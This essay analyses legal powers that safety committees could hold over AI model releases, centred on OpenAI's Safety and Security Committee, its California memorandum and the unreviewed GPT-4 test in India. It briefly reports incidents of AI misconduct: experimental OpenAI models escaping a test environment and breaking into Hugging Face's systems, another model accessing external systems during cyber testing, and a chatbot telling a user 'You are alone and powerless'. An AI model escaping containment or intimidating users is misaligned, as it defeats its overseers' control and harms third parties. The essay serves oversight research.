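# Vetoes, delays and escalation duties for safety committees over AI model releases

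## The powers a law could give a safety committee

A safety committee is a body inside or attached to an AI developer that reviews whether a model is safe enough to release. Some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have such a committee. Others assign the work to a single officer or divide it among several teams. Usually the committee advises and the company's executives decide. A law could keep that arrangement, or it could give the committee some power over the release, ranging from making management publish its reasons to forbidding the launch.

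### How a model reaches the public, and who decides

Training produces the model's weights, a very large file of numbers. The developer's staff usually work with the model before anyone outside does, which is called internal deployment. During this period, evaluators test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and engineers add safeguards such as filters that block dangerous answers. The developer may then open the model to selected customers, or to everyone through an app or a programming interface, and can still watch for misuse and cut off users. If it instead publishes the weights for download, it cannot take them back.

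A rule about releases must define one of these steps as the release event, which triggers the committee's authority. But harm can occur before that event. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, and the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A committee whose authority began at public launch would have had no authority to act in this case.

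Large companies, especially in finance, often divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies this model to AI. The first line runs the business and answers for its risks. The second supports, monitors and challenges the first. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board of directors independently of management. An advisory safety committee does second-line work, but a committee that can forbid a release takes on some of the first line's responsibility for the decision, so someone else has to check the committee.

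At OpenAI, the second-line body is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company. It reviews whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and its recommendations range from approving deployment to asking for more tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group's participation. The framework's second version dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another.

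Anthropic relies on one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. Afterward, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board. But the board and the trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other developers' models already pose.

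The officer's duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", which on paper looks close to a veto. But the procedure has no rule for settling a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and the officer is a member of staff. The board and trust sometimes give approval too, but for a periodic report that does not come out with each new model. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Such a review gives the trust a second opinion but does not stop a launch.

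Executives can hold a model back voluntarily. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that much depends on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic's pause was voluntary, and no outside rule obliges the company to continue it.

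Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They found it unclear who holds the final decision or a right of veto. This seems partly at odds with another of their results. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for having a protocol for go/no-go decisions, and the six best, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made clear who decides and on what basis. The policies probably describe how a model gets approved in more detail than how anyone could refuse it. Those that name a decision-maker typically name the executives.

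The scores for separate functions fit that reading. Only G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, documented a dedicated risk committee at management level. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for any function that challenges management's decisions. Naver, a South Korean company, was unusual in leaving the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils, but the later one refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company's real practice may be better or worse than its score. Most of Anthropic's scores rest on a policy it has since rewritten.

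### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a developer called Corvane plans to release a new model to paying customers on March 2, 2027. Its safety committee receives the test results on February 15 and concludes by February 19 that a determined user could get around the safeguards against biological weapons in an afternoon, and that engineers need until March 30 to fix them. Management thinks the committee is overstating the danger. It has signed contracts that assume an early March launch, and it expects a rival to release a similar model within weeks.

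**Advisory review** lets a committee examine a planned release and make recommendations, which management may ignore. Corvane's committee sends a memo on February 19 asking for a delay until March 30. The executives read it, disagree and launch on March 2. People outside the company may never learn that the memo exists. The committee can rely only on persuasion and on any fear management has of a resignation or a leak.

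**Comply or explain** lets a company depart from a recommendation if it publishes its reasons. Corvane still launches on March 2, and on the same day it posts its reasons for considering the safeguards adequate. Customers, investors and journalists can judge those reasons, but only after the model is out. If nobody has the job of checking the explanation, a paragraph of generalities will probably be enough.

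An override is a decision by management or the board to release a model against the committee's advice or despite its hold. An **override notice** is a required report to a regulator that an override has happened or is coming. Suppose the law requires five days' warning. Corvane's executives overrule the committee on February 24 and notify the regulator on February 25. The regulator can ask for the test results, call the chief executive, or use any emergency power it has under another law. If it has no such power, or does nothing, the launch goes ahead on March 2. If the law had allowed notice after the launch, the regulator could have learned of the dispute too late to affect the date.

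A **suspensory hold** stops one release for a limited time, after which the release may proceed unless someone acts. On February 22 Corvane's committee orders a hold of 28 days, counted from the planned launch, so the model stays closed until March 30. The engineers can use the four weeks to repair the safeguards, but management could also just wait for the hold to expire. The hold's strength depends on how the law lets it be renewed or lifted. It works as a veto if the committee may renew it without limit, but is only advice if management may lift it alone.

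A **binding veto** lets the committee forbid a release, and management cannot lawfully override it. If the committee votes no on February 22, the company cannot lawfully launch the model on March 2. It cannot launch on March 30 either if the repairs fail to satisfy the committee.

The wording of a veto determines what happens if the committee does not act. Inaction blocks a release if the law requires the committee's approval, but allows it if the committee only has a right to object before a deadline. Voting rules therefore matter too. A high quorum makes inaction more likely, which helps whichever side the law's default favors. A deadlock procedure, which sets who decides and by when if the committee and management cannot agree, can limit the damage, but the committee loses its veto if the procedure gives management the final decision.

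| Power | Who acts first | Who can override | If nobody acts | Who bears the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory review | Committee recommends | Management, freely | Release on March 2 | Company, only if it chooses to wait |
| Comply or explain | Committee recommends | Management, if it publishes reasons | Release on March 2 | Company, if it would rather wait than explain |
| Override notice | Committee objects; management must report before overriding | Management, unless the regulator has a separate power to intervene | Release on March 2 | Company, for any notice period that runs past the launch date |
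| Suspensory hold | Committee orders the hold | Board, regulator or court, if the law allows it | Release on March 2 without a hold; on March 30 once the committee has ordered one | Company and waiting customers, up to a fixed limit |
| Binding veto | Committee refuses, or withholds approval | Nobody in the company; perhaps a court or regulator on appeal | No release if the law requires approval; release on March 2 if the committee may only object | Company and waiting customers, with no fixed limit |

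The company pays for most of the delay in every row, while the public bears much of the harm if a dangerous model is released too early. That mismatch is the main reason to take the decision away from management. But committee members don't lose revenue when a launch is late, so a committee with a veto may block releases too often.

### Should the decisions bind?

In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier consider whether the decisions of boards that companies set up voluntarily should be legally binding. They think a board with binding decisions would probably be more effective at reducing risk, and that creating one would be a more credible commitment to safety. But they expect many companies to resist giving up that power, and they note that the law may limit how much of it a company can hand over. The paper is conceptual, so the claim about effectiveness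 is a reasonable expectation that hasn't been tested by comparing binding and advisory boards.

Much of Schuett and colleagues' analysis depends on whether the ethics board is inside or outside the company. An external board is a separate legal entity, so the company can sign a contract that makes its decisions binding. Even then, the board cannot physically stop a release, and the worst legal consequence for a company that ignores it is liability for breach of contract. The contract could also include an override, for instance by letting the directors reverse a decision if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. They consider binding decisions by an internal board "very difficult, if not impossible" to secure. Senior management can disband an internal board, and its members are more exposed to reprisals. However, an internal board has better access to information, because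 its members know the company and hear things that outsiders have to ask for.

In 2023 the only such board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram content, not on AI models. Other boards could put pressure on a company only through publicity. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. The resignations embarrassed Axon but also effectively ended the board.

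A statute could give an internal committee the legal force it cannot get from a contract, forbid the company to dismiss members for how they vote, and apply whether or not the company agrees. The committee could then keep its inside knowledge without depending on management's goodwill. The committee would still need supervision, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board with substantial powers might need an oversight body of its own.

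Another objection is that if one developer pauses while the rest carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic now gives this reason for declining to commit to pausing regardless of what other developers do. A law that covered every developer would only partly answer the objection, because each committee would still decide for its own company. A strict committee could hold back a model while a laxer one elsewhere let a similar model through.

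### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to supply theirs to regulators, but neither gives an internal committee the power to stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would introduce time-limited emergency orders in the United States, but it is still only a proposal. Public controls are also limited in many other countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for matters such as deployment control.

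China comes closest to a statutory veto. Its Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, trial rules in force since December 2023, require companies whose AI research touches ethically sensitive areas to set up an ethics review committee. Work covered by the rules may not begin until the committee approves it. The committee can also demand changes, refuse approval, or suspend or end a project already under way. These powers apply to research and development, and the rules do not require a separate vote to launch a finished model. If a committee approves a project and later doubts the product, its clearest remedy is therefore to suspend the project before the launch.

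## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: a veto held by contract

Schuett and colleagues thought that a company could make an external ethics board's decisions binding by contract, but could hardly do so for an internal one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee falls between the two. It belongs to a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and oversees a separate company, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. The nonprofit controls the company, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. In October 2025 OpenAI promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would have the power to halt a release, and that a contract between the nonprofit and the company would back that power.

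### From recommendations to a power to delay

OpenAI's board created the committee on May 28, 2024. When OpenAI (2024) announced it, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. It included four directors, one of whom was Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of the company's technical and security leaders, so some members were reviewing work they were responsible for. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined later in 2024, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member.

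The 90-day review led to a stronger committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published on September 16, announced that Kolter would chair an independent board committee with three other directors and without Altman. Executives would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and it could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. But the announcement gave it this authority "along with the full board", which left unclear whether it could already impose a suspensory hold alone or had to persuade the board first, in which case its power was still close to advice. The board had set out the committee's authority in a written resolution a day earlier, but OpenAI had not published that resolution as of September 2026.

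In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit would continue its charitable work but no longer control the business. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI had reason to seek the agreement of both California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. After reviews lasting more than a year, both agreed not to object to a revised plan that kept the nonprofit in control. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the state had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

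### The California memorandum, clause by clause

The most detailed commitments are in a memorandum of understanding between the California Attorney General's office (2025) and the nonprofit, dated October 27, 2025.

Paragraph 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit, so the company's board cannot abolish it. The nonprofit and the company must also sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under an approval right, a release is normally blocked if the committee does nothing. But the memorandum ties the right to "current practice" before the restructuring, when, according to OpenAI's public description, the committee shared its authority with the full board. Kolter also said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

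Paragraph 11 is clearer. It lets the committee require safeguards, up to and including stopping a release, even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, those thresholds determine which safeguards a model needs. Management therefore cannot overturn a halt by showing that the model met the framework's requirements. The committee can act because it sees a danger the framework does not cover or because it does not trust the test results.

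Under paragraph 8, the company's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and not the financial interests of stockholders "or any other interest". The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The rule relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter depart from the usual way a board manages a company. A director who votes to release a model early because the company has promised it to customers would breach this duty. But directors can often restate a commercial reason as a mission reason. They might argue that a delay would help a less careful rival, and a court would have trouble telling whether they were sincere.

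Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the company's directors regularly get, along with anything else they receive about safety. The chair therefore has access to much of what the company's directors know but does not owe their duties to stockholders. The other committee members may sit on the company's board. Paragraph 14 required that, within a year, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board, but did not require that director to join the committee.

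The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, though it requires 21 days for certain other changes, such as a change of control of the company. OpenAI must also "promptly" give the attorney general the approval contract and any material amendments to it. Disputes under the memorandum go to San Francisco Superior Court, and the memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing.

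Delaware obtained similar commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power to halt releases, the same rule about the mission and the same separation of the chair from the company's board. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

### Two formal requests for delay

For some time, outsiders could not tell whether the committee had ever delayed a model. In November 2025 Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but he would not say whether it had done so, because its proceedings were confidential.

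In May 2026, Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit challenging OpenAI's turn toward profit. He said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring. On many other occasions, he said, the committee had asked questions or sought more data before its final review, and the model had come out later as a result. He added that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. The jury later sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

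This is good evidence that a committee can delay releases at a company under heavy competitive pressure. But the public account of the testimony does not include which models were delayed, for how long, what the committee wanted fixed, or whether OpenAI had already promised anyone a launch date. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee's judgment, or that the committee asked only for delays they could easily accept.

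Kolter spoke of "requesting" delays both in 2025 and at the trial, although the memorandum lets the committee *require* them. When management agrees to a request, the committee's power to require a delay isn't tested. The informal delays may be better evidence of the committee's real power. If models waited while the committee gathered data for a final review, its approval was a normal step before release, and it could slow a launch without a confrontation.

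### What the public does not know

OpenAI has not published the contract that contains the approval right. Not For Private Gain could not confirm that the contract remained in place, though it presumed that OpenAI was complying. Without the text, outsiders cannot know whether the committee must approve each release or only the company's general procedures. They also cannot know how many votes a refusal takes, whether the full board can reverse it, or whether there is a procedure for deadlocks.

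The scope of "safety and security" is also uncertain. Kolter has described it as ranging from biological weapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on mental health. On that reading, the approval right could cover much of what the company does. A narrower reading would limit it to the severe risks in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has not publicly explained which reading it uses.

The committee's power over internal deployment is unclear. Paragraph 9 covers both "model development and deployment", which suggests that the approval right can reach training and testing, but the strongest measure paragraph 11 names is halting a release. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee could have prevented that only with a power over testing, and only if it had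 known about the risk and acted in time.

The Preparedness Framework adds to the confusion by leaving the release decision to leadership. As Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026, the framework did not reflect the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt a release, which OpenAI had confirmed to the attorneys general. An employee who followed the framework would not learn that the committee's approval might be necessary.

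### The September 2026 critique

Soon after the restructuring, the coalition Not For Private Gain warned about the committee's resources in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), arguing that part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. In its 2026 report, the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help oversee the company, though it had hired for grantmaking and general operations. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

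OpenAI has many safety staff. In testimony reported by The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), Kolter described several teams that evaluate models, build safeguards and investigate problems. These teams can give the committee test results and technical advice, but they work for the executives whose decisions the committee reviews. If a team leaves a problem out of its briefing, directors with no staff of their own may never hear of it.

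Paragraph 13 of the memorandum offers a remedy by obliging the company to provide, free of charge, the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore already demand analysts for the committee. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with this paragraph "potentially noncompliant", although the relevant support agreement is not public and the company may be providing help that outsiders cannot see.

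The critics' second complaint was that the two boards overlapped almost completely. When they wrote, all ten directors of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI had named to the committee in 2024. His company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its Poe service. The nonprofit, which the committee belongs to, also has a financial interest in growth and could lose a great deal from a late launch. In the restructuring it received 26% of the company's equity and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. In its 2025 analysis, the coalition worried that the warrant might bias the committee toward speed.

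OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. This argument is reasonable for most business decisions, since two hostile boards could paralyze a company, but it is weaker for safety decisions, where the committee exists to disagree with the company when necessary.

The third complaint concerned the Hugging Face intrusion. Not For Private Gain did not know whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led up to it, or whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain models during testing. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. The coalition welcomed this but doubted the committee had the capacity to do so.

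Not For Private Gain marked the power to halt releases "compliant" in its table of commitments, based on Kolter's testimony. It marked three other commitments "potentially noncompliant": the duty to consider only the mission, the resources owed to the nonprofit, and the independent majority on the company's board. The intrusion is only indirect evidence on the mission duty, because poor monitoring can result from ordinary mistakes as well as commercial haste.

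### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI does not appear to have answered the report point by point. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, Сизов (2026) wrote that the committee has the final say over releases such as Astra, whose training OpenAI had partly paused in August. OpenAI did not reply when TechCrunch asked for Kolter's view of the company's approach to safety after the recent incidents.

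The OpenAI Foundation filled the vacant position on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, a founder of the Alignment Research Center who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. Christiano joined both the nonprofit's board and the committee, but is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board. His appointment met the requirement for a second nonprofit-only director about seven weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review marking the agreement's first anniversary, called this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sat on both boards.

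The appointment matters more inside the committee than that count suggests. If the other members have not changed since 2025, two of the committee's five members now have no seat on the company's board. They could still lose a vote to the other three, but Kolter no longer has to be the only independent voice. The new member, Christiano, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano also said that joining was not an endorsement, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

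Outsiders can still verify little. The memorandum requires the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least yearly. Not For Private Gain asked the company to use the first report to explain the committee's powers, staff and past interventions. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so the natural deadline was late October 2026. As of early December, no report appears to be public.

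OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Their findings could give the committee evidence from outside the company, if they reach it before a release decision.

### If the company ignored a halt

If the company released a model that the committee had refused to approve, the committee probably could not sue in its own name, because it is part of the nonprofit and not a separate legal entity. The nonprofit could sue for breach of contract and ask the court to order the company to withdraw the model. But the nonprofit's board would presumably have to authorize the lawsuit, and most of its directors also sit on the company's board.

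The nonprofit can act faster, because it appoints the company's directors and can remove them without going to court. With the present boards, though, the nonprofit's directors would be removing themselves or their colleagues. Investors also have some power, because a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve months. That vote could not remove Kolter or Christiano, who are not on the company's board, but it could cost other committee members their board seats.

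California's attorney general could go to San Francisco Superior Court under the memorandum. But the memorandum is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and the company is not a separate party, so the state might have to argue that the nonprofit broke its promise by letting the company disregard the committee. A judge could then order the nonprofit to use its contract and its control over the company's board to make the company comply. That would be slower than an order against the company, and a court that acted weeks after launch could not undo harm users had already caused.

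Charity law gives both states a second route. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. According to the 2025 analysis by Not For Private Gain, either attorney general could intervene if the nonprofit failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the committee itself allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. A contract claim arises only if the company ignores a halt the committee has ordered, so if the committee approves every release, only the directors' duties are left to enforce.

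The memorandum gives customers, employees and the public no right to sue under it. They can complain to an attorney general, as a coalition of advocacy groups did in May 2026. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked Bonta to examine whether the nonprofit's governance and its adherence to the memorandum provided enough independent oversight.

Bonta did sue OpenAI six months later, but on other grounds. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's office, 2026) names both the nonprofit and the company, and alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state wants binding orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each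 defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards since the intrusion.

The case shows that the state can sue the company directly under general laws, without first proving that the nonprofit broke the memorandum. It does not test the committee's veto, because nobody alleges that OpenAI ignored a halt. In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by withholding detailed information about other incidents. If that is true, the memorandum's regular meetings and notices have not given the attorney general enough information to judge how well the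 committee is working.

### What the parties could amend away

The committee's powers come from several documents, and some are easier to change than others.

| What might change | Who would have to agree | Role of California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| The contract containing the approval right | The nonprofit and the company | Receives material amendments promptly |
| The committee's authority | The nonprofit's board | Receives advance notice of material changes, with no minimum period |
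| The committee's members, other than the chair's independence from the company's board | The nonprofit's board | None under the memorandum |
| The company's mission, or the nonprofit's sole right to appoint its directors | The company, with the nonprofit's written approval | Receives 21 days' written notice |
| The memorandum itself | The nonprofit and the attorney general | Must consent in writing to end it |

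Since the same people dominate both boards, the boards could fairly easily agree to weaken the contract. They could not lawfully abolish the approval right while the memorandum stands, because paragraph 9 promises one. But the attorney general has no broad power to approve changes to the contract, and would have to persuade a court that a particular amendment went too far.

The boards could also weaken the committee without amending anything. They could read "safety and security" narrowly, appoint more cautious or more compliant members, or leave the committee without staff. None of these steps would necessarily breach the memorandum, and the public might not notice them. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which will add pressure from new investors. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the committee's contractual rights will survive the sale.

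## What counts as a release: GPT-4 in India and the wording of statutes

A power to halt releases covers only the steps that someone recognizes as releases. OpenAI ran into this problem before it set up its current committee, when it shared a review body, the Deployment Safety Board, with Microsoft. In 2022, Microsoft gave users in India a version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed.

### The board that OpenAI and Microsoft shared

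Microsoft (2023) described the board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold had to go to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Staff prepared a written record of how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, and the review included exploring what the model could do. Microsoft then ran its own review of the product built around the model. By late 2023 the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

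Microsoft's paper describes a review but does not explain whether the board could refuse a release, or what would happen if one company went ahead anyway. The reviews seem to have been careless at first. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until 2023, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) courtroom report.

The phrase "first release" leaves unclear whether a limited preview counts. People using a preview already have the product. But Microsoft counts gradual release among its safety measures for Bing Chat, its search chatbot, because engineers can fix problems that appear in a limited preview before more people get the product. Someone who thinks of previews this way could sincerely regard one as the last stage of testing before the release that the board has to review.

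### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said in a June 2024 New York Times story, carried by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. The board found out through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and according to Kokotajlo it did nothing to stop a wider launch.

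Microsoft denied this. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. OpenAI's spokesperson responded to the story by defending the company's safety record in general terms. According to Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet summarizing a New Yorker investigation, Microsoft reversed itself after the investigation appeared and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew about it beforehand, although according to the same account OpenAI's leadership was unaware of it.

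Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under cross-examination she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI.

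Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it, Madhyamam reports. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book on OpenAI, includes this omission in its account of how the directors came to distrust him. It also describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman told them that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The directors relied on the chief executive to tell them what the safety board had decided, so they could not easily notice when the company bypassed it.

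Fortune (2023) described a user in India named Gupta who had disturbing exchanges with an earlier version of the chatbot months before the February 2023 launch. One message read "You are alone and powerless", and when Gupta brought up sharing screenshots, the chatbot called the idea futile. It isn't certain that this version ran on GPT-4. Semafor pointed out at the time that Microsoft had not at first revealed its testing in India or what it might have learned there.

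No public account explains why Microsoft went ahead. It may have thought the test did not count as a release, or it may have simply ignored the board. Microsoft already had the model and ran the search engine, so the board would have needed Microsoft's cooperation in either case.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed approval

A second dispute concerned a new version of an existing model. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Altman had falsely told her the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. According to AI Directory, Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive and lawyer, gave a different account from Altman's, and Murati sent the model through the board anyway.

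Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended instead that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site in California. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits hired by Musk's side, to assume this was true. Schizer replied that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

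Murati and Molo were probably talking about the same model, and they cannot both be right about the review. Murati's account is better evidence because she was describing under oath what she had done, while Molo was arguing for a client. Although her testimony gives only one side of a private conversation, it supports the claim that Altman tried to skip the board, but not the claim that the model was released without review.

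A safety committee with an absolute veto over releases may never get to vote if an executive or a business partner can decide that a deployment does not count as a release. That decision does not override the committee, so a law requiring notice of overrides would not cover it. A statute therefore also has to name who decides whether a deployment counts as a release.

### The wording of three laws

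A legislature that wanted to create a veto for safety committees would probably borrow its wording from existing laws and bills.

The July 22 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination ...". Access does not count as deployment if its "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. California's SB 53 has almost the same definition and the same exception. The federal bill mainly adds a reference to interstate or foreign commerce.

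Neither definition depends on payment or the number of users, so a free preview for a few hundred people is a deployment unless they are mainly there to test the model. A developer can describe almost any preview as a test and holds most of the evidence about its own purpose.

The European Union's AI Act relies on "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the Union market for the first time. Supplying it for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity is enough, even if it is free. The Act's recitals give programming interfaces and direct downloads as examples. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a developer could not claim the exemption just by calling a public preview a test. However, the definition covers only the Union market, so a trial confined to India would not count.

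Internal deployment falls outside "deploy" in both American texts, because a company's own staff are not a third party, but separate duties cover it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's safety framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to use a model internally. The developer would also have to send the Commerce Department a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. For the very largest developers, licensed outside verifiers would have to assess those risks too. SB 53 has a similar reporting duty. Under it, large developers must also describe how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term the law does not define. The European recitals exclude purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

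**Partner access** counts as deployment under the American definitions, even with a confidentiality agreement, unless the partner is mainly developing or evaluating the model. The U.S. House text lets a developer postpone its public report when it deploys a model under confidentiality for security reasons, but the developer must still give the report to the Commerce Department by the time it deploys the model.

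The Indian test exposes a gap in this wording. The first event that could have counted as a release was OpenAI's transfer of GPT-4 to Microsoft, before any Bing user saw the model. OpenAI could have argued that Microsoft was only evaluating it. If that argument had succeeded, perhaps nobody would have had to report Microsoft's later trial, because the bill places the reporting duty on the developer, and Microsoft had not developed GPT-4. A drafter could close the gap by ending the exception as soon as a partner gives anyone else access.

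**Changes to an existing model** need a separate trigger. The FRONTIER Act would require a new report when a developer deploys a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change in how the model is deployed that makes a catastrophic risk assessment necessary, such as enabling fine-tuning, adding a feature or releasing weights. Giving an existing model new tools, such as control of a web browser, can therefore count.

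Fine-tuned versions fit this definition less well. If a developer retrains its model to be better at biology and sells it through the same interface, it has changed the model but not the deployment, so the rule might apply only if the result counts as a new model. The definition is also partly circular, because a change counts only if it calls for a risk assessment, and someone has to judge that before doing the assessment.

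SB 53 refers instead to a "substantially modified version" of a model, and leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides what qualifies. This wording suits fine-tuned versions better, but it fits open weights poorly, because a developer that publishes the weights of a model already on sale has not modified the model.

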